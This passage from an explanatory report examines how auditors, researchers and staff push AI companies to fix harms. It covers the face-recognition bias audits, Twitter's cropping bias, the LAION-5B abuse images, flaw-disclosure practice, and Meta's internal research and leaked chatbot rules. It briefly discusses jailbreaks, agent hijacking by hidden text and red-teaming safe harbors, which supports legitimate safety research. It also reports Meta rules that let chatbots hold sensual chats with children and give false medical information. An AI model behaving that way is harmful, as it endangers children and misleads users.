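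Wood's main objection was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature of Rekognition. They tested the one that describes a face, for instance by guessing its gender, but police use the one that matches a face to a particular person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the news coverage. Wood and ITIF were right that an error rate for guessing gender does not measure how often the software would point police to the wrong person. Buolamwini replied that companies should check for harmful bias in every system that analyses faces, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

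Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. So the bias Buolamwini had warned about extended to matching, at least in much of the industry. The results do not show how Amazon's software performed. Wood had said that outsiders could not download it to test it away from Amazon's computers.

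He also complained that the auditors had not said what confidence threshold they used, and said Amazon advised police to accept only matches scoring at least 99%. The comparison with IBM's figures shows how much a threshold can affect results. But customers do not always follow such advice. According to Biometric Update, a sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". A test at the recommended setting would not have measured how the product performed as this office used it.

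Wood also said that the researchers had tested an old version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the August retest and before its publication. The company had also run its own test on more than 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. AWS did not publish separate error rates for the women in each group, the comparison at issue. Wood said that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the audit's result and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

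About 45 researchers from universities and industry then sided with the auditors. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that they signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Some worked for Amazon's competitors, so they were less independent, but they also knew how such systems work.

### Faults outside the test

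A company can improve its score on a test without improving the product. Anyone could have rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark from its published description, so engineers might have tuned their software to those faces. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested companies' software on a different set of faces for *Saving Face* (2020), using photos of 80 celebrities divided equally among the same four subgroups. Microsoft's largest gap in identifying gender was 0.25 percentage points, and Amazon's was 0.5. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

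The improvement on gender therefore carried over to new faces. Amazon's result also fits Wood's statement that the company had been improving its software, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came after the bad publicity.

The same researchers then tested how well the software guessed people's ages, counting any guess within eight years as correct. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems both had gaps of about 29 points, and both were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the task that the public has seen them fail. That is plausible, but there was no earlier test of the age feature to compare with. The four groups of celebrities also differed in age, which makes it hard to tell how much race or gender contributed.

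Companies can also make their products harder to test by restricting access, because the Gender Shades method depends on the company selling its product openly. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from the API that anyone could use, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the retest. Raji and colleagues saw some good in this, since fewer developers would build on flawed software. But large customers might still be using the software, and auditors could no longer check it cheaply.

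Measuring and closing a gap may also require photos of people whom existing collections leave out, and those people may never have agreed to take part. IBM published a set of a million varied faces in January 2019, citing the audit. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quotes a company representative as saying that "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini had informed the work. Two months after the release, NBC revealed that IBM had taken the photos from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them (Rivero, *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, 2020).

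### Limits on sales to police

Even if face recognition worked equally well for everyone, a government could use it to track protesters or members of a minority. Buolamwini made this objection from the start, writing on the MIT Media Lab page that "even flawless" face analysis could be abused. On this view, an audit that measures only accuracy may help a company sell a more dangerous product.

Accuracy still matters to a person whom the police might arrest because of a false match. A fairer error rate reduces that risk but does not settle whether the police should use the software at all. Some proposed US laws would have made audit results a condition for using face recognition. Raji and colleagues opposed using their method this way. They argued that audit results could justify stopping a product but could not, on their own, justify releasing one. They also questioned whether software should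 guess people's gender, since it may exclude transgender people even when its answers count as correct under the test.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made different promises when they limited sales of face recognition during the George Floyd protests of June 2020. IBM made the broadest promise, telling Rivero that it had stopped researching and developing face recognition, no longer sold it to any client, and had been winding down existing customers' access for months. Amazon stopped police use of its software for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated it.

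The audit's influence on these decisions is harder to trace than its influence on the software. IBM had closed its public tool nine months before the protests, after the bias findings and the Flickr story. It also had less business to lose than Amazon and Microsoft, which sold face recognition to more clients. Deborah Raji, who had led the 2018 retest, still thought IBM's withdrawal would make it easier for lawmakers to regulate the other companies.

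The companies' limits have since diverged. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause with no end date. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw the features that guessed a person's gender and age, including the one Gender Shades had tested. In 2023 IBM took a contract with the British Home Office for a system that helps police and immigration staff match fingerprints and photos. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not for mass surveillance, but the contract is hard to reconcile with having stopped selling face recognition to any client. These announcements are several years old, so they are weak evidence of what the companies sell to police in 2026.

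All three limits were voluntary. "Private companies are still really the ones deciding how this tech will be used," Katie McInnis, a policy counsel, told Consumer Reports after IBM's announcement.

### What outsiders cannot see

Buolamwini and Gebru could measure how often the software failed but could not tell why. None of the three companies said which photos it had trained its system on. Only IBM's API gave a confidence score for its gender labels, and none of the three let users adjust the threshold for choosing one label over the other. When IBM changed its training photos and its neural network at the same time, outsiders could not tell which change had helped.

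Companies publish some information about their AI systems. Google publishes model cards, which are short documents that describe what a model does and how well it performed in tests. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" and Meta publishes "system cards". For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) showed examples of such documents to 19 people who worked on AI law or for civil society groups, and asked what they thought of them.

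The interviewees thought the documents were worth having but had trouble using them to protect people. Many of the documents described the model and its training data, whereas the harm usually came from how people used the model. One interviewee was glad that a model card addressed the kind of error that Gender Shades had found, but worried that companies would treat accuracy as the only concern. "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better," this person said. Another noticed that Meta's explanation of how Instagram chooses posts gave only some of the rules. This interviewee wanted the whole list, to work out which rules might hurt which groups, and suspected that Meta had chosen to show the dullest ones.

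The interviewees also suspected that companies would document their safest and most polished systems and say little about unfinished or risky ones, where criticism would be most useful. They saw why a company might hesitate to write down a possible harm, since a court may later treat the document as proof that the company knew about it. Civil society groups in the United States also often get results by shaming companies in public, so a company that tells them about a weakness may be giving them material for their next campaign.

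Disclosure can also shift blame onto customers. One interviewee thought Microsoft's transparency note put the responsibility for using the system wisely on customers, when it should have explained the choices Microsoft had made and how these limited what customers could do. Another objected that listing serious limitations did not excuse selling a product that was bound to cause problems.

Several auditors asked about decisions that testing the finished software could not reveal, such as who had decided that the problem needed an AI system, which measures counted towards staff promotions, and how much the people who labelled the data were paid. Internal safety staff may know some of the answers, or know whom to ask. An auditor who learned, for instance, that a team's promotions depended on overall accuracy would have a reason to look for groups for which the system was less accurate.

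The interviewees' views of company motives are suspicions. The researchers did not check what the companies had left out of the published documents. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were in the United States. The researchers did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research that a technology company was paying for, so the harshest critics may be missing.

Some interviewees already advised companies privately on models still in development. They said companies tended to consult them about systems that were in good shape and to avoid showing them systems whose basic purpose the interviewees might dispute. They wanted rules that would make it safe for companies to ask for criticism earlier.

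## Choosing between private reports, coordinated disclosure and publication

An outside critic with evidence of a harm has to decide whom to tell first. A private report lets the company decide what to do and when. In coordinated disclosure, the critic tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to respond before publication, as Gender Shades did. The critic can also publish without warning the company.

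### What each route asks of the company

A private report works only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Most of these policies come from computer security, where a flaw usually means a way to steal data or take over an account. Companies accepted reports of unauthorised access to data every time the subject came up, but they accepted reports of harmful or insecure output only 10 of the 22 times that came up.

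Security staff may refuse a report because, for example, they cannot patch the problem or an attacker would gain nothing from it. But if they refuse a report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the safety staff who would want the report may never see it. Piao and colleagues also recall researchers who told several companies that one invisible change to a text could disrupt their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

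Coordinated disclosure adds a publication deadline to a private report. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice back 30 years in computer security. The usual period is 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). A deadline can help internal staff, who can tell a product manager that the flaw will become public whether or not the team has fixed it. They then have to reproduce the flaw, fix it and test the fix before the deadline.

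A 90-day disclosure deadline suits bugs that engineers can patch, but some AI flaws can't be patched. Google rejects reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, partly because preventing them fully "may be completely infeasible". When a company asks for more time, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the problem is hard or the company is stalling. In its policy, Anthropic tells researchers to give notice before they reveal a flaw and says it asks "only to coordinate on the timing", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

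Critics can publish without anyone's permission, and publication reaches the people at risk and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw, as well as the company. The company may take a public position before its engineers have tested anything, and staff who later agree with the critic have to contradict their executives. Amazon disputed the 2018 retest of its face software as soon as the results came out.

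### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter (now X) learned of a harm through its users' posts. Since January 2018 it had automatically cropped photos to fit its feed, around the point where a model trained on eye-movement records predicted viewers would look first. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the system favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users spent the weekend testing it on people of different races, genders and ages (Tech Brew, *Behind the scenes*, 2021).

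These examples could not show how often the problem occurred, because people tend to share the most striking cases. One user ran a more careful test of 92 trials, using a standard set of face photos on white backgrounds, and the system favoured Black faces.

Twitter replied on October 1 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It said it had tested the system before release, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published that test, and promised to run a more rigorous one and to rely less on automatic cropping. The original test was too small to rule out a modest bias. If a system chose white faces 54% of the time instead of the 50% expected under equal treatment, a test of 200 trials would fail to find a statistically significant difference, by the usual standard, about four times in five.

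Two members of Twitter's machine learning ethics team worked with a researcher from another team on the new test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) joined photos of two celebrities from different groups side by side and recorded which person the system chose. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. The company published the main results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

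| Comparison | Group the system favoured | How often it chose that group (equal treatment = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The test confirmed the users' complaints about race, although the average gap was smaller than the viral examples might have suggested. Some users had also complained that the system favored men, but the test found that it favored women.

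Even a small gap could matter because the system always cropped to the single highest-scoring point. If two faces in a photo scored almost the same, everyone who posted it would still show the same person and hide the other. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the model favoured contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their photos. That would also fit the result on white backgrounds, but they called the explanation speculative.

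Users had also complained that the system cropped photos of women to their bodies. In what the team called a preliminary check of 100 photos of each gender, it found no more than three crops that missed the head, and these centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a separate study by outside researchers, examined the problem using full-length photos with logos in the background, and also tested Google's and Apple's cropping.

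The internal researchers recommended removing the automatic crop rather than adjusting it. Even a system that chose each group half the time would cut people out of photos without asking the person who posted them. In March 2021 Twitter began testing a display that showed photos of standard shapes in full, and by May it had released this to everyone using its phone apps, with a preview for the person posting. The company concluded that how to crop an image was "a decision best made by people". In September it was still working to remove automatic cropping elsewhere.

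Within two weeks of Madland's tweet, and before the new test, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping, so public criticism seems to have prompted the promise. The internal measurements then made it harder for Twitter to back out. If the larger test had also found no bias, the company could have defended the feature. Twitter also gave up little, because users liked seeing whole photos. A company whose customers pay for the disputed feature would have more reason to resist.

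### The bounty and the end of the team

The ethics team then invited outsiders to look for what it had missed. Security teams have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined Twitter as the team's director after the cropping dispute, proposed a similar bounty for finding bias. Anyone could examine the cropping code and submit an analysis between July 30 and August 6, 2021. Twitter ran the contest with the bounty company HackerOne and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and awarded $7,000 in prizes, as Tech Brew reported in *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

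The team had about four weeks to get the contest approved by the legal, security, marketing and budget departments. Reminding people that the chief technology officer had approved it helped, according to Tech Brew. Twitter had also already published the code, which eased worries about trade secrets. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the system favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and preferred English text to Arabic in memes. The team's own study had covered only race and gender, and had treated race as either Black or white.

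The contest's judges had to compare harms without an agreed scale, which is harder than checking whether a hacker can break into an account. The scoring gave extra points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on harms to small groups, such as transgender people, who may suffer the worst harms. The league still supported the contest, but said companies also needed internal teams, outside auditors and regulation.

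Twitter's openness led to more bad headlines, including one from NBC News that called the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. An executive at another company could reasonably have decided not to try the same thing. Twitter was also already abandoning the feature tested in the contest, so the contest did not show what the company would do about bias in a product it wanted to keep.

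Chowdhury hoped to make the bounty permanent, but in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off her and most of the team in mass job cuts. Outsiders could still use the paper and code the team had published, but Twitter had lost most of the people who knew how to handle new reports.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Some evidence is illegal to possess, which makes the choice of route harder. LAION-5B, a dataset published by the nonprofit LAION for training AI, contained links to more than five billion captioned images from the public web. Developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In September 2023, another researcher told David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, that some captions suggested child sexual abuse, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel searched the dataset with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool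 that checks images against known abuse images.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. According to Fortune, the Observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify the images and reported the original links to the police. It also showed the study to journalists before publication. LAION says it first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before their release in December.

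LAION took the dataset down as soon as it heard. In its 2024 announcement of the cleaned dataset, it complained that Stanford had known of the images for weeks or months and should have told LAION before telling the press. It argued that the delay left harmful links available for longer. LAION's quick response supports the complaint, because a private warning would probably have brought the dataset down sooner. However, 404 Media found public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such images might be in their data.

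Even if Stanford had warned LAION privately, LAION could not have recalled the copies other people had already downloaded. By publishing, Stanford could at least tell those people that they might be holding illegal images. Giving LAION a few days' notice, with a fixed publication date, would probably have allowed it to respond first while still warning people who had copies. But Stanford would have had to trust LAION not to play down the findings before they were published.

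The two sides cooperated afterwards. Thiel, the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, gave LAION lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from an image or a link. LAION could match these against its records and delete links without opening any image. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links. Many of these were probably dead, so 2,236 is an upper limit on the number that led to known abuse images. The two charities' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so LAION needed Thiel's evidence to find at least 1,089 of them, nearly half.

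Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Stanford had recommended that people stop distributing those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the AI company Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of the re-release. The timing alone does not show that Runway was responding to Stanford.

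### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who wants to report a flaw privately may first have to break the company's rules to find it. Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of service of seven AI companies in 2024 and found that they often banned what safety researchers have to do, such as getting a model to produce hate speech or bypassing its safeguards. The researchers knew of people who had lost their accounts during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, who was investigating whether its image generator copied film images.

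"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. It could not protect anyone from criminal charges. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. It could also let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers to approve.

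Criminals might claim to be researchers to get this protection. Under the proposal, people's conduct would be judged afterwards, and anyone who had stolen data or harmed users would lose the protection. Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection in 2024, but each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could hardly rely on it.

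### A shared system for reports

Many AI flaws affect several companies, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised a proposal by 34 authors for reporting such flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful output, they would also say how often it appears in response to relevant prompts, because an engineer may be unable to tell from a screenshot alone whether the fault is rare or common. A new coordination centre would send the report to every company affected and decide when to publish. Companies would pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security ones.

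Some of the same researchers have built such a system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting channels and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The information requested varied widely, from seven fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US research organisation. The researchers' own form has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. Users can then download the report or send it to several companies and databases at once. For child sexual abuse images, the form instead directs users to the proper authorities, because attaching the evidence could be a crime.

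Longpre and colleagues consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and say several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to the reporting system. Researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had already found, but no one has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What companies have adopted

By late 2026 AI companies had taken up parts of these proposals. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the limits were unclear. In March 2026 it launched a bounty for safety flaws that its security programme does not cover (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private contests, and most output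 that merely breaks its content rules.

Piao and colleagues counted nine companies that actively encouraged reports of AI flaws by August 2025, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Google had a separate channel for reporting abuse. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised some legal protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention it. Such a promise may cover only security research, as several did in 2024.

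In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard legal safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to sue researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support them if someone else takes legal action against them. The announcement listed Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as HackerOne customers but named no organisation that had adopted the new terms. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it benefits when companies invite more testing.

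### How closely critics should work with companies

Critics disagree about how much to cooperate with the companies they study. One argument for cooperating is that a company's own staff can act on good evidence. Twitter's researchers had the authority to recommend a change to the product, and colleagues who could build it. Chowdhury left a start-up she had founded to join them. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, she said she would be disappointed in a job that consisted only of publishing papers, which academics could also do. She wanted to change products, and valued regular meetings with senior executives.

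Cooperation can also correct a critic's mistakes before they become public, because the company may know that the critic tested an old version or misunderstood a setting. Internal staff also need data to confirm the harm, and LAION relied on Thiel for this. If the critic refuses all contact, staff may have only a news story to show their managers.

The first argument for keeping a distance from AI companies is that they control researchers' access. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections might never get an answer. This impression came from informal conversations, mostly with people already doing such research, so it isn't evidence of how common favouritism is. But a researcher who needs the company's approval for the next project has a reason to soften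 criticism of it in the current one, even if nobody asks them to.

Researchers also described colleagues choosing safer subjects to avoid trouble, so the public would never learn of the harms they decided not to study. Companies can also control outside testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects the testers in its network, commissions their work and decides who does what. Evaluators working under contract face a similar difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and a dozen other groups objected in 2023 that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

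Critics can send a company their data, answer its engineers' questions and correct real errors while refusing its money and giving it no say over what they publish or when. Thiel helped LAION only after publishing, when LAION could no longer influence the findings. Independence is harder to keep when the evidence exists only inside the company, because the critic then has to accept some of the company's conditions or do without the evidence. A safe harbor would let anyone who followed its rules test products already on sale without first winning the company's favour, but it would not give them access to internal records or unreleased models.

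## Using outside attention to win a decision inside the company

When critics publish evidence of a harm, a company's executives often have to respond quickly. Internal safety staff can use that moment to get approval for work that managers previously had no time for. They can also point to stories about other companies, or to the threat of one about their own.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, studied what had persuaded companies to put more resources into responsible AI. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in industries such as finance, health care and entertainment. All of them had seen or influenced how their company set its priorities. The researchers looked for strategies that had succeeded, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often the same strategies fail.

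### Arguments borrowed from outside

All 16 interviewees named bad publicity, and especially the fear of it, as a major motive. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". Several found examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. In 2019, staff had asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. An executive can dismiss that question as speculation, but it is harder to dismiss a case in which a similar company wrongly thought its system was under control.

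Thirteen of the 16 interviewees mentioned customers. One at a bank said people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. Another, at a small company that makes hiring software, said the company would make no profit unless it won the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that could not risk using biased systems. The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes teams that got support for making a model's decisions easier to explain after customers asked for it. A customer's request gives staff an immediate financial argument, while the benefit of avoiding a scandal is uncertain and may be years away.

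Nearly everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed brought up the law, mainly because of the fines. One person added that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can embarrass a company if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. This argument can persuade an executive to fix a problem, but it can also make the executive nervous about anyone writing the problem down.

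Seven interviewees said that news of some companies mistreating or getting rid of their responsible AI teams had given others a reason to set themselves apart. For a smaller company, a reputation for responsibility may be cheaper to build than a powerful model. But one interviewee pointed out that no one agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can claim to be responsible without doing much.

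Deng and colleagues identify four kinds of arguments that staff use to persuade leaders. Staff can argue that the work will take little effort, that it will protect profit and reputation in the long run, that customers want it, or that a present or future law requires it. The legal argument is especially effective in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Several of the studies they reviewed warn against relying too much on profit, because a company may then adopt a fairness tool for the publicity without addressing the harm.

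The evidence does not show which argument works best. Most of it is staff describing what they think persuaded their managers, and only two of the 161 papers in the review used controlled experiments.

### Having a fix ready

Public attention fades, so staff who start designing a fix after a story breaks may finish too late. One person told Wang and colleagues that their own team kept its measurements ready so that product teams asking for help wouldn't wait long. Another waited until the company moved to new hardware and made a fairness change as part of the move.

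Staff also prepare how they will present the problem. Three interviewees recommended combining a number with a story, so executives can see both the size of the harm and what it is like for a user. Many said the story was easier to find than the number.

A fix is easier to approve if the product team knows how long it will take. One interviewee used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and work on the harm during that time. Teams accepted this because the delay was limited. But they only had to show that they had worked on the harm, so the product could still hurt people after launch if that work failed. Another interviewee offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they were already dealing with a problem.

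The staff made these compromises because they had little authority. One interviewee said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel," and regretted that the more radical changes never happened. Staff who ask only for what a product team will readily accept may get many small fixes and never raise the main problem. A public scandal gives them a chance to ask for more, if they have already worked out what to ask for.

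### Attention without power

More attention does not always give staff more influence. Eleven of the 16 interviewees said that the rise of generative AI had made people more aware of what AI could do and the harm it could cause. But in many cases, excitement about building the new products outweighed the concern. One interviewee at a large company said that more people now saw why the work mattered, but that the work had gained "less momentum than the business".

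Fear of bad press can also lead companies to hide their work on responsible AI. An interviewee at a social media company said it was doing such work but was too scared to talk about it publicly or make it visible in any other way, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Only this one person described such secrecy, so the study cannot show how common it is. When a company keeps this work secret, internal staff have no public promise to hold executives to.

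Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists work with experts to distinguish empty statements from sincere attempts that failed. That would weaken one reason companies have for secrecy, though a company with a real harm to hide would still prefer silence.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced years of outside pressure over what its own researchers found. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company (then called Facebook), gave a large set of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that company researchers had told colleagues that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

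Facebook said the Journal had misrepresented the research. The figure referred to girls who already had body-image problems, and the company said that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, teenage girls who were struggling more often said Instagram helped than made things worse. These were teenagers' own opinions about Instagram's effect on them, so they could not prove that it caused the harm or that it was safe, but they were a reason for the company to investigate further.

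Within two weeks of the first story, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Because it had not yet released that product, it gave up less than it would have by changing the Instagram that teenagers already used. The states' response took much longer. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that a group of state attorneys general began investigating after the newspaper reports, and that 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023.

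The states' lawsuits revealed other internal disputes. In one, Meta staff had consulted 21 independent experts about image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The Washington State Attorney General says that Instagram's head of public policy told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". Zuckerberg then allegedly cancelled a meeting on the subject and vetoed the staff's proposal. If this account is right, the staff lost the decision even though they had good outside evidence and had taken it to the person with the most authority. The experts had advised the company privately, so Zuckerberg could refuse without having to explain himself in public.

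### Claims that lawyers limited the research

Haugen's documents existed because Facebook had paid people to study harms and write down what they found. In September 2025, other current and former employees told Congress that Meta had since restricted such work. They said its lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children using its virtual-reality products. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. But Meta could have approved that many studies and still controlled what the researchers wrote.

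A court has since read some internal messages on a related subject. The District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to teenagers and, during discovery, received four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta asked for them back, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described the documents in an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

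Two of the documents relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The lawyers worried that government investigators could use the findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk it posed in lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give Meta's executives. If lawyers weaken a presentation like that, the people who could approve a fix may never learn how serious the problem is.

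All four documents were dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing a group of federal lawsuits over the same subject. Williams ruled that Meta could not keep them confidential, because privilege does not protect advice sought in order to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed such advice, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if nothing was deleted or destroyed, lawyers could still have stopped some research from being done or kept findings out of reports, as alleged.

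In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused Meta's request to overturn the order, ruling that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber had supported Meta's request.

Federal judges in California reached different conclusions about Meta's documents. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that one let Meta keep certain documents about its research on young users confidential. In June, another protected messages with company lawyers who had urged an employee to alter a set of slides, but Meta had to hand over more versions of the slides, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026). A company that involves its lawyers in research therefore cannot be sure whether a court will later expose their advice.

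### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed it to give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

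According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was real but said the examples involving children were mistakes that went against its policies. That is hard to reconcile with the approval of several departments. The case shows that internal staff sometimes approve rules that permit a harm instead of objecting to it.

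Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. The reporter's questions led within days to a change that the internal review had not produced. Senator Hawley's office (2025) published a letter to Zuckerberg the day after the story, and Senator Edward Markey argued that Meta had revised the rules only because they had become public. Markey had written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023, almost two years earlier, before outsiders knew what the rules allowed.

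Removing a passage from a rulebook does not by itself change how a chatbot behaves. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it announced it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

Willison (2025) thought the document was grim, but said such rulebooks are some of the best descriptions of how AI systems are supposed to behave. He wanted AI companies to be more open about them. If Meta had published its rules, critics could have objected to the passage about children before the company used it. A company that expects to publish a rule also has a reason to read it more carefully. But after a leak like this one, a cautious company might give such instructions orally or in vaguer terms.

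### Where the cases stand

In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. That phase of the trial led to a $375 million judgment. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit how its chatbots interact with children, and restrict the hours people under 17 can spend on its platforms, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said that it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content.

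The states' federal trial began in California on August 18, 2026, and ended early when Meta agreed on August 26 to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories, without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of this depends on whether competitors accept similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge approved the deal the same day, but raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

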